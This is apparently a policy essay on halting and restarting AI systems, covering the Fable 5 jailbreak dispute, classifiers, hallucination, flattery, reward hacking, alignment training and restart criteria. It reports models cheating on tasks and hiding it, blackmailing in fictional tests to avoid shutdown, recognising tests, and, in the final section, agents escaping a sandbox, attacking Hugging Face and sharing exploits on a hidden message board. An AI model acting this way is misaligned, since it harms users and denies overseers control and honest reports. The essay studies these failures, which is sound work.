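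The comparison with other models also does not address the government's broader fear. Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. If so, Haiku 4.5 could not match what the workaround exposed. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability specific to Mythos, and it can cite its own tests and Moussouris's reading of the report. The officials' account relies on unnamed sources and on NSA work that outsiders have not seen. The public evidence better supports Anthropic's description of Amazon's technique, but the NSA may have known of something worse.

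The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, was the obvious body to judge the dispute. In July, members of Congress asked Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, what the order was based on. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler replied that "it wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and he named CAISI as the body responsible for such assessments.

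There are two accounts of CAISI's conclusions, both second-hand. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had rejected Anthropic's first changes as insufficient, which led to further fixes. Both accounts could be true, because safeguards can be strong overall and still miss a particular technique. But if Anthropic's account is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly even of the old safeguards, over which the government had shut the model down. Outsiders cannot easily check either account. Earlier in June, administration officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety.

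The two sides also disagreed about Anthropic's behaviour. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company had initially maintained that the issue was not real and that it would do nothing. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. According to an official, Anthropic said on 12 June that Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. Anthropic's side told Fox Business that there was no retreat and that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

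The White House may have had other motives for the halt. Semafor, cited by Tom's Hardware, reported that it acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said that officials never raised this when discussing the jailbreak. If the suspected access was a reason for the halt, no change to Fable 5's safeguards could have addressed it. Sacks denied that the halt was connected to Anthropic's earlier clashes with the government, such as the Pentagon dispute.

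### The new classifier

Fable 5 already had classifiers to catch dangerous hacking before the halt. Anthropic deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this band of requests a safety margin. A wide margin makes the classifiers more likely to catch every harmful request, and someone who gets slightly past them may only reach harmless material. Anthropic had given Fable 5 its widest margin yet, and says that the jailbreaks reported so far had gotten little further than this band.

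During the halt, Anthropic trained an improved classifier to target the behaviour described in Amazon's report. When it blocks a request, the user receives a notice and the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

That figure covers only one technique, so it does not show how often a different jailbreak would succeed, and Anthropic does not say how many attempts it is based on. Even for the known technique, a small failure rate matters if an attacker can keep trying. If exactly 1% of attempts got through and each was independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of at least one success. The real risk should be lower because Anthropic puts the failure rate below 1%, says the answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker, and monitors accounts for misuse.

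The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic has not said how much more often. Many users had complained before the halt that the safeguards were too broad. When the classifier blocks a programmer's request, a weaker model answers it instead.

In the terms used earlier, the classifier is a mitigation. Anthropic describes no change to the underlying model, which can still find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report if a request gets past the filters. The company says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It expects people to find more of them in Fable 5 and has opened a channel for researchers to report them.

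Amazon supported the return. Amy Herzog, the chief information security officer of its cloud business, AWS, wrote in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that its testers had helped improve the safeguards and that the result further reduced the risk of misuse. Amazon had reported the problem, which makes its endorsement more credible, but it also earns money from selling Fable 5 and owns part of its developer.

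### What the halt contributed

How much danger the halt prevented depends on which account of the jailbreak is right. If Anthropic's tests are accurate, it prevented very little, because anyone could have got the results in Amazon's report on any day of the halt from GPT-5.5, or from Opus 4.8, which Anthropic was still selling. N in the earlier formula fell to zero for Fable 5, but people could move the same uses to other systems. If the NSA was right that users could remove the guardrails, the halt kept the public from abilities that no other generally available product offered. But then a classifier aimed at one technique would be a weak reason to bring the model back, unless the government's tests covered much more than Amazon's report.

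The halt also gave the engineers time, but they probably did not need the model to be off. A developer can train a new classifier and test it on a private copy of the model while the public service continues, then deploy it once it works. Anthropic did something similar in August, when it retuned Fable 5's biology classifier with the model in service. That change let more harmless requests through, so it was less urgent than closing a security gap, but it shows that replacing a classifier does not require a shutdown. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic plans to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed their severity.

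Without a halt, Fable 5 would have kept running with a known gap during work on a fix. Anthropic might have reduced the risk by temporarily blocking a much wider range of security requests, a partial halt affecting one function. Defenders would have lost some useful help, but everyone else could have kept using the model. The block might have failed if the jailbreak worked by disguising the request, so it would have needed testing first.

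The pressure the halt put on Anthropic justifies it better than the time it allowed for a fix. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor and knew that a stricter classifier would annoy its customers, so it had reasons not to change the safeguards. Once the models were offline, it had strong reasons to satisfy the government quickly, particularly as it was preparing to go public. The US official who spoke to Axios said that Anthropic's engineers had come to Washington to show that they had already resolved everything, and that they made further fixes only because CAISI and the NSA objected. If that is accurate, the government obtained stronger safeguards than Anthropic would have chosen by itself. But the official was defending the policy, and Anthropic says that it moved quickly to close the gap even though it thought the risk was low.

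The government never found out whether threatening a shutdown would have been enough to make Anthropic fix the problem. Anthropic says it had 90 minutes, too little time to train and test a classifier, so it could comply only by withdrawing the models. A deadline of a week or two, with a shutdown as the penalty, would have shown whether Anthropic was willing to act. That deadline would have been reasonable for the narrow fault Anthropic describes, though officials who believed the guardrails were already useless would have thought it too long to wait.

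Anthropic could therefore technically have added the classifier without a suspension. Whether it would have added one as strict, or as soon, depends on what was said in the disputed conversations of 12 June.

The halt had a further result that may outlast the classifier. When the controls ended, Anthropic made four commitments to the government:

- It will give officials earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, together with their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
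- It will investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, tell the government about them, and share the new safeguards for independent testing.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for the government's tests.
- It will work with the government and other developers towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic had already worked with the government on testing for nearly two years, and US officials had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. An executive order of 2 June had also set out a voluntary framework for the government to examine advanced models for up to a month before release, as ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports.

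After the halt, declining to follow the route in the order looked riskier. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow it, according to S&P Global. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, was already being careful. On the day Mythos 5 returned, it released its new GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

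Lutnick attached conditions to the return. According to a letter seen by Reuters and described by DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to cooperate on protocols for its current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that the specific terms have not been disclosed, so the public cannot tell what would count as a breach.

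By September, Lutnick was saying that the administration trusted Anthropic. "They've done what we asked," he said in an interview reported in Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

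## Why the underlying faults are hard to remove

A bug in ordinary software usually comes from particular lines of code, which a programmer can read and rewrite. A language model's behaviour comes from training, which adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's output scores well. Any one answer depends on a great many weights. Engineers can inspect them all, but they seldom know which ones produce a fault or what else those weights do. Amodei has called this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology".

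Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model, and some hope to read a network as a programmer reads a program. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain two obstacles to this in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. A single neuron, one of the network's basic computing units, can take part in several unrelated computations. Some weights also connect parts of the model that have no useful relation to each other, so an engineer who reads them will find apparent mechanisms that do nothing or make the output worse. Turner and colleagues studied such weights in a one-layer model, far simpler than any commercial system.

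In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, takes a more hopeful view, arguing that the field misread its early evidence of tangled neurons and can now understand most neurons even in very large models. If that is right, finding the source of a fault should become much easier. Developers would still have to remove the fault while leaving everything else intact, and they usually change a model by training it further, which alters many weights at once.

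Some faults stay hidden for a long time. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes an earlier paper by Elhage and colleagues, who observed that creators and users routinely discover problem behaviours years after training. Retraining can also suppress a fault in the situations engineers test while leaving it in others.

### False statements

Language models sometimes state falsehoods fluently and confidently, which researchers call hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to how developers train and score models.

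Training begins with pretraining, which fits the model to a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining would lead to errors even if the text contained none. They compare producing statements with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can act as such a judge if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. The two error rates are then linked:

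error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures one kind of mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text. The 2 appears because valid and false statements each make up half of the judge's test. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, and |V|/|E| is also small for birthdays, since each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones. A model that cannot tell right birthdays from wrong ones must therefore state many wrong ones.

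Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Further training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage it. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for admitting ignorance. On such a test, a model that is 60% sure of an answer scores 0.6 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. A developer who tunes a model to score well on these tests will end up with one that guesses.

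"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes a test from May 2025 in which DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, was asked three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. This example shows the fault but doesn't measure how often it occurs. Any overall error rate would depend heavily on the questions, since a model is much more likely to make up an obscure birthday than the capital of France.

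Some false statements disappear as models improve. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials, answering two or three, while DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem before answering, counts letters reliably. But working step by step cannot recover a birthday the model never learned. Letting the model search the web helps, but the scoring still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing.

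Kalai and colleagues propose reducing hallucination by changing how benchmarks score answers. A correct answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn zero, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence level stated in the question. If t is 0.9, the penalty is nine points, so a model that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points from guessing and does better to abstain. They want the main benchmarks to use this rule, because a separate hallucination test would have little effect while all the other tests reward guessing.

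One developer could train its own model this way, but the model might then fall in the public rankings. Halting that developer's product would give its engineers time to retrain it but would not change how everyone else scores models. The repair also has a drawback for users, because a model that always says "I don't know" makes no false statements but is useless.

### Flattery

OpenAI's April 2025 rollback is the best-documented case of a developer removing a faulty version without removing the tendency behind it. The company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), which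 reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI rolled GPT‑4o back quickly and without interrupting service. But *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement, announced the rollback while fixes were still being tested. Users returned to the older model, along with any milder tendency to flatter that it already had.

In a longer account published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the update combined several changes to training, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. On that assessment, there was no single, obviously faulty change to find and remove.

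OpenAI's tests before release had not caught the problem. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and relied on the evaluation and user trial results. It has since said it would add such a test.

The tendency to flatter persists in newer models, though the evidence is thin. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security startup launched in December 2026, lists a score of 17.0% on its flattery benchmark for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a Google model from November. That score is not evidence of whether OpenAI solved the problem in its own models. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects public complaints about AI agents, and its automated classifier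 labelled 328 of 3,607 reports, or 9.1%, as flattery. Nobody has verified the reports, and people mostly post when something annoys them, so the figure is a poor measure of how often flattery happens.

A repair would need a reward that separates what pleases users from what helps them. OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That seems sensible, but long-term satisfaction takes longer to measure than a thumbs-up, and a user may stay satisfied for quite a while after the model has talked them into a bad decision.

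### Jailbreaks and hidden instructions

Prompt injection is closely related to jailbreaking. An attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and an AI agent that reads them while working for somebody else may carry them out. Both attacks work because a model receives its developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of any web page as text, and has to learn from examples which text to follow. Training can make it better at this, but attackers can keep writing text that differs from the examples.

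In a public contest from 16 to 27 November 2026, Gray Swan invited people to break models' safeguards, and 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded. The success rate was lowest against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, at 0.3%, and highest against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, at 11.4%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 231 tries for an even chance of breaking GPT-6.1 Terra's safeguards, and about six for Nemotron's.

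Attempts are not really independent, because skill varies. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants broke anything. A skilled attacker will probably need far fewer than 231 tries, while most people could try many times and still fail. Gray Swan's separate tests of safeguards against help with biological weapons put the chance that a single attempt succeeds at 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship, and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

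Developers do not promise to close this gap, and Anthropic thinks closing it is probably impossible. A particular jailbreak is easier to deal with. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, describes training a model directly against one as sensible, and a classifier such as Fable 5's can screen for it. Both are mitigations. A developer might instead try to remove the underlying ability, but the knowledge that helps an attacker exploit a software vulnerability also helps a defender find and patch it.

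### Cheating on tasks

An agent cheats, or "reward hacks", when it satisfies the check on a task without doing what the task was for. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an example from Gray Swan's tests. An agent asked to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

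The likely cause is reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching a result. If an automatic check determines whether the model has reached it, anything that passes the check earns the reward, including a trick, and the model becomes more likely to use tricks.

Gray Swan's test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. The table lists some of the models and the share of runs in which each one cheated. The figures come from Gray Swan, Faisal and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

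| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

A range this wide, even among one company's models, suggests that developers can greatly reduce cheating. But it doesn't show how, because the models differ in many ways besides their training against cheating.

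These faults are also hard to measure. Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspectors and AI judges both make mistakes. The benchmark plants shortcuts in coding tasks so that software can detect when an agent takes one, but it catches only the planted shortcuts. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that in everyday work, agents sometimes write up failed work so persuasively that an AI reviewer believes it succeeded, occasionally even when the reviewer was told to look for that exact trick.

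Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, used an AI monitor to look for cheating in its tests of hacking ability, and treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. All five leading models it tested cheated, and when testers asked them about it afterwards, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. One model, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised concerns about forbidden actions and then took them anyway, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. So explaining the rules more clearly may not be enough to stop the cheating.

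How often an agent cheats can also depend on what it sees other agents do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, which could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a cheat that had been accepted. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved to a new problem with an empty record, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen no cheat. A developer who tests agents one at a time would miss most of this effect.

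To repair the fault at its source, developers would have to find the training tasks that reward tricks and correct the checks. This is laborious because a large model trains on many kinds of tasks, and a check may look sound until a model defeats it. The repair may also have benefits beyond reducing cheating. InternetUA describes an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

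### How far alignment training carries over

Developers try to prevent misbehaviour in general with alignment training, which is meant to give a model good aims and conduct. Its value depends on whether the good behaviour a model learns from training examples extends to other situations. Researchers at Anthropic have given rather different answers to this question within the same year.

Kutasov and colleagues worked on a fault in the Claude 4 models, which in fictional tests sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The researchers first tried the obvious remedy, training a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in very similar situations. This reduced the misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%.

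They then changed the examples so that the AI explained its ethical reasons as well as declining. The rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much training text. The most efficient material was very different from the test: a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. It worked as well as the larger set of examples while using one twenty-eighth of the text, and the resulting model also behaved better in a broader assessment. But when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution (its statement of how Claude should behave), the rate went back up to 19%.

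Training directly on cases like the test improved the test score without improving results on separate audits, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that this makes the remaining misbehaviour harder to detect. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the two commercial models Anthropic trained this way, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5. The researcher Neel Nanda gives another reason to distrust its scores in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Sonnet 4.5 appeared 0% misaligned in Anthropic's tests, but it had recognised that they were tests.

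Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) gave another Anthropic team's gloomier view in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Results on a related method also conflict. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how they should behave before giving them ordinary alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could then adopt different values, depending on the documents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of such documents tended to disappear after reasoning training and did not carry over to more realistic tests. Kutasov and colleagues, however, had found that the benefits of their documents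 survived later reinforcement learning. The laboratories used different models and documents, and OpenAI describes its results as early, so nobody yet knows which finding is more typical.

The two Anthropic accounts are compatible if we take *Teaching Claude Why* to show that alignment training can carry over to new situations, and Lindsey to describe how often it does. Kutasov and colleagues concede that they tested only a limited set of situations. Anthropic has used their techniques in every commercial model since Opus 4.5, yet Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have since attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Some of those incidents may involve older models, but they are still a good reason to give Lindsey's assessment more weight. Developers should assume that retraining has improved a model's behavior only in the situations where someone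 has checked it.

### When a halt gives time for repair

The time a halt provides is most useful when researchers already know what to try and can try it offline. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude searched the literature, proposed methods and trained models to reduce ten kinds of failure. Claude found changes that improved the benchmarks for all ten without making the models less capable, and the public didn't have to use the models for this to work. But Kutasov and colleagues also improved benchmarks by training on cases like the test, so some of these changes may have raised scores without removing the underlying fault.

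Even when the method is known, a repair can take longer than people expect a temporary halt to last. The Fable 5 halt lasted 19 days, which was enough time for a new classifier. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.5, with much better alignment training, that November. If Anthropic had withdrawn Opus 4 until it had a deeper repair, customers might have waited six months and would then have received a different model.

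The time gained by halting a system is less useful for faults that show up only in real use. OpenAI's evaluations missed the flattery in its GPT-4o update, and users in its trial preferred the faulty version. The company saw the problem within two days of full release. If it had held the update back, it might have continued to think the update was an improvement. OpenAI now plans to let volunteers test some updates before release and comment on them directly. This could help, though volunteers may also prefer the flattering version.

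Real use matters most for discovering such a fault. Once developers know about it, they can often build a test and work on it offline, as OpenAI set out to do for flattery. Vaid reproduced the spread of cheating among agents in experiments, without a live product. Developers can therefore still do useful work if a system is halted after they discover the fault, but halting it earlier mostly delays the discovery.

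Finding the cause of a fault may get harder. Investigators often rely on the reasoning a model writes down before it acts, and Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than its predecessors without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team now spends much of its effort examining the model's internals to trace unwanted behaviour to its causes. If that research succeeds, engineers will be able to do more during a halt.

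Some faults have no known fix. Nobody knows how to make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, for example, so a halt that lasted until this problem was solved would have no foreseeable end. Whoever ordered it would have to accept either a permanent ban or something less than a repair.

### Whether a large reduction is enough

Defenders of repair in service can reply that a fault doesn't have to be eliminated. People accept cars and medicines that sometimes fail, and if a fault is rare enough, the system may do more good than the fault does harm. The reductions on record are substantial. If Gray Swan's rates held in ordinary work, 100,000 tasks would involve about 62,800 cases of cheating with Gemini 3.8 Flash and about 800 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Most individual failures also seem to be minor. In the collection of user complaints, the classifier rated 79% as negligible or as a loss the user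 could recover from, and 3.4% as severe.

This reply is convincing when the failure is a false statement in a draft that somebody will check, or a clumsy shortcut in code that a programmer can undo. It is less convincing when use is growing quickly. If a developer cuts the failure rate to a tenth and customers then give its agents ten times as many tasks, the number of failures stays the same. AISI adds that the harm could grow even at a constant rate of cheating, because more capable models may find tricks that do more damage and are harder to detect. Vaid's experiments also suggest that a low rate for single agents may not hold when many work together.

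An average failure rate is least reassuring when someone is trying to cause the failure and even one would be unacceptable. If a developer cannot reduce the risk from such a fault enough, it can leave the dangerous function switched off and keep the rest of the system running, much as Google did when it removed the "gorilla" label from Google Photos.

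## Deciding when a halted system may return

Whoever halts a system also has to set restart criteria, the conditions under which it may return. These are fairly easy to write when engineers can remove the fault completely. When engineers can only reduce the fault, somebody has to decide how much improvement is enough, and a developer that is losing customers will tend to favour a low threshold.

A restart can depend on a date, a named change to the system, a test result or a regulator's judgement. Developers can meet any of these conditions without repairing the fault, and each one gives them a reason to work on something different.

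### What each kind of criterion encourages

If a halt ends on a fixed date, the developer only has to wait. California's ban on chatbot toys ends on 1 January 2031 whether or not the toys have become safer. A date does tell customers how long they will need a fallback, and it prevents a halt from continuing merely because nobody acts to end it. It is more useful as a deadline for deciding whether the system may return. The authority then has to choose what happens if the evidence is still unclear on that day. Letting the system return by default means that the authority has to prove it is dangerous, instead of the developer having to prove it is safe.

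One possible condition for return is a specific change, such as a new classifier or an extra layer of security. Outsiders can often check whether the developer has made the change, which is an advantage over vaguer promises. But whoever sets this condition must have diagnosed the fault correctly, and the developer has no reason to look for other causes once it has made the change. Fable 5 returned with a classifier aimed at one reported technique, but the underlying model kept the abilities that had worried officials.

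If a halted system may return once it passes a test, the developer can use any method that works and doesn't have to diagnose the fault. The developer might then train the system to pass the test without fixing the fault. Anthropic's researchers found that training on cases close to a test raised the score without improving behaviour elsewhere. An outside tester can make it harder to train for the test by keeping the questions secret and replacing them after each attempt.

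Without a written standard for restarting, a regulator can consider evidence that nobody anticipated when the halt began, and a developer has no standard to train the model against. But a developer may win the regulator over with offers that have little to do with the fault. Anthropic's promises of earlier access and computing power, for example, may be valuable to the government but do not change how Fable 5 answers a request. A regulator can also be too cautious, because the public will blame it for an accident after a restart but will seldom notice the benefits lost to a delay.

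### The Boeing 737 MAX

The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX is an example of a halt that ended with a repair. Two of the airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019 and lifted the order 20 months later, on 18 November 2020.

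Investigators had identified what the software did wrong, so the FAA could specify what had to change. The new software had to compare two sensors and switch MCAS off if their readings differed by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS could push the nose down only once each time the aircraft pitched up too far, and never so hard that the pilots could not pull it back up. Pilots also had to train in a simulator. An engineer can check the sensor rule by feeding the flight computer two readings six degrees apart, and MCAS should switch off every time.

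Nobody can yet write a rule like that for a chatbot's tendency to flatter people, because no identifiable part of the model produces it. A regulator could require a chatbot not to flatter, but that only restates the goal. If the regulator instead required a particular classifier or training method, it would not know whether this was enough to stop the flattery.

Regulators made some mistakes with the MAX. The FAA had approved the original design after leaving much of the checking to Boeing employees. After the first crash, it reminded pilots how to respond if the software went wrong and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The FAA was still relying on this mitigation when the second crash happened four months later.

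The restart criteria also covered only the problems that people had found. In January 2024, a panel blew off a 737 MAX 9 in flight because the bolts that should have held it were missing, a fault unrelated to MCAS. Even a successful repair is therefore weak evidence about faults that nobody was looking for.

### How many clean trials are enough

If nobody can specify the defect, a restart has to rest on tests of the system's behaviour. Suppose a system completes n trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

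(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate an upper limit on a failure rate when testing has found no failures. After 300 trials without a failure, for example, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. If the rate were higher, a run that long without a failure would have less than a 5% chance of happening.

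The table applies the rule to the invented system from earlier, which handles ten million uses a day.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 10 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 1 |

Any failure raises the bound, to about 4.7/n with one failure in n trials and about 6.3/n with two. A developer that sees one failure in its first three million trials would need about 4.7 million trials in total, with no more failures, to rule out a failure rate above one in a million.

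Somebody also has to judge each trial. At one minute each, three million trials would take a person 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years, so in practice another AI system would do most of the judging. If that system misses half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. The testers would have to measure the share it misses, which they can do only by having people check a sample.

Repeated attempts can also let a bad system pass. A system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of a clean run. If the developer makes a trivial change after each failed attempt and runs new trials, the system has about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. A regulator therefore needs to know about every attempt, including the failed ones.

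Testers can run fewer trials if they know which requests can trigger the fault. Suppose that only one use in 1,000 involves such a request. Then 3,000 trials of such requests without a failure would indicate a failure rate below one in 1,000 among them, and below one in a million across all uses. This takes far fewer trials than testing a random sample of all uses, but it assumes that the other 999 uses never trigger the fault. That assumption is hardest to justify when the fault is new and nobody understands it.

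### Where the calculation breaks down

The rule of three requires trials that resemble real use. A developer collects millions of real requests a day while a system is running, but none after a halt. The developer can replay old conversations, but what a user types next depends on the model's last answer. If the repair has changed the model's answers, the rest of the old conversation no longer follows from them.

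A staged return can restore the supply of real uses. If the invented system came back for 1% of its traffic, it would handle 100,000 uses a day and reach three million in 30 days. But if its true failure rate were one in a million, those three million uses would produce three failures on average. Whatever the rate, a trial long enough to rule it out would produce an average of three failures if the system did fail at that rate. That may be acceptable when the failures are false statements in draft documents, but not when they involve helping people make pathogens.

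OpenAI used a staged return earlier in 2026 for a model that could work by itself for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company gave staff limited access, saw failures that its tests had missed, and paused the model's use. OpenAI then built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions and can interrupt it.

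To decide whether access could resume, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged that what they missed was low in severity. In one missed case, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on the machine it was using. The command did no damage because it timed out, not because the safeguards blocked it, though OpenAI might have called the case minor even if the command had worked.

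Replaying known failures is a sensible minimum test, since a system that still fails in the same situations should stay off. But a small set of replays gives only a loose bound on the failure rate and little evidence about new situations. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

The rule of three assumes that future requests will resemble the trials, but attackers look for requests that the trials left out. A model could answer three million ordinary requests safely and still fail against the first person who finds the right wording. Testing against attackers therefore requires red-teaming, in which skilled people or AI systems try hard to break the safeguards. The results are hard to convert into a failure rate because they depend on the testers' skill and how long they try.

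Since no current model resists every jailbreak, a workable criterion for return has to separate serious jailbreaks from trivial ones. One option is Anthropic's severity scale, which depends largely on how much more a jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools already allow.

If that measure were used to decide restarts, a halted system could qualify for return without any change to it, because a jailbreak becomes less severe whenever rival models catch up. That is reasonable if the question is how much harm the halt prevents, but less so if every developer points to the others' products to justify its own. Anthropic has promised to work towards an industry standard, but that standard is to be voluntary, so a high rating on Anthropic's scale would not by itself oblige another company to switch a model off.

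The calculation fails if the model behaves better whenever it detects a test, because three million clean trials then show only how it behaves under test. More trials of the same kind do not help. Testers can make the trials look more like real work, for instance by replaying real sessions, or they can study the model's internal activity for signs that it has recognised the test. Neither method can rule out that the model recognised it.

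### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI paused some of its work twice in the following months. Both pauses affected training and internal use while customers could still use its products, so neither was a halt in the strict sense. But OpenAI still had to decide when models it could not fully trust were safe to run again, and it published more about that decision than developers usually do.

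OpenAI had already made one such decision badly. In early July, agents caused an outage in an internal software service. The security team blocked a known weakness, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and the company then resumed its tests of the models' hacking ability. By 8 July, agents had regained internet access and rebuilt an unauthorised message board they used to share discoveries, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The attack on Hugging Face began within days.

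The early-July restart met a named-change criterion because the team had made the changes it thought necessary. But the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant, although another team had seen signs of it in late May. They had fixed a security weakness without realising that the models were cooperating to exploit such weaknesses. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

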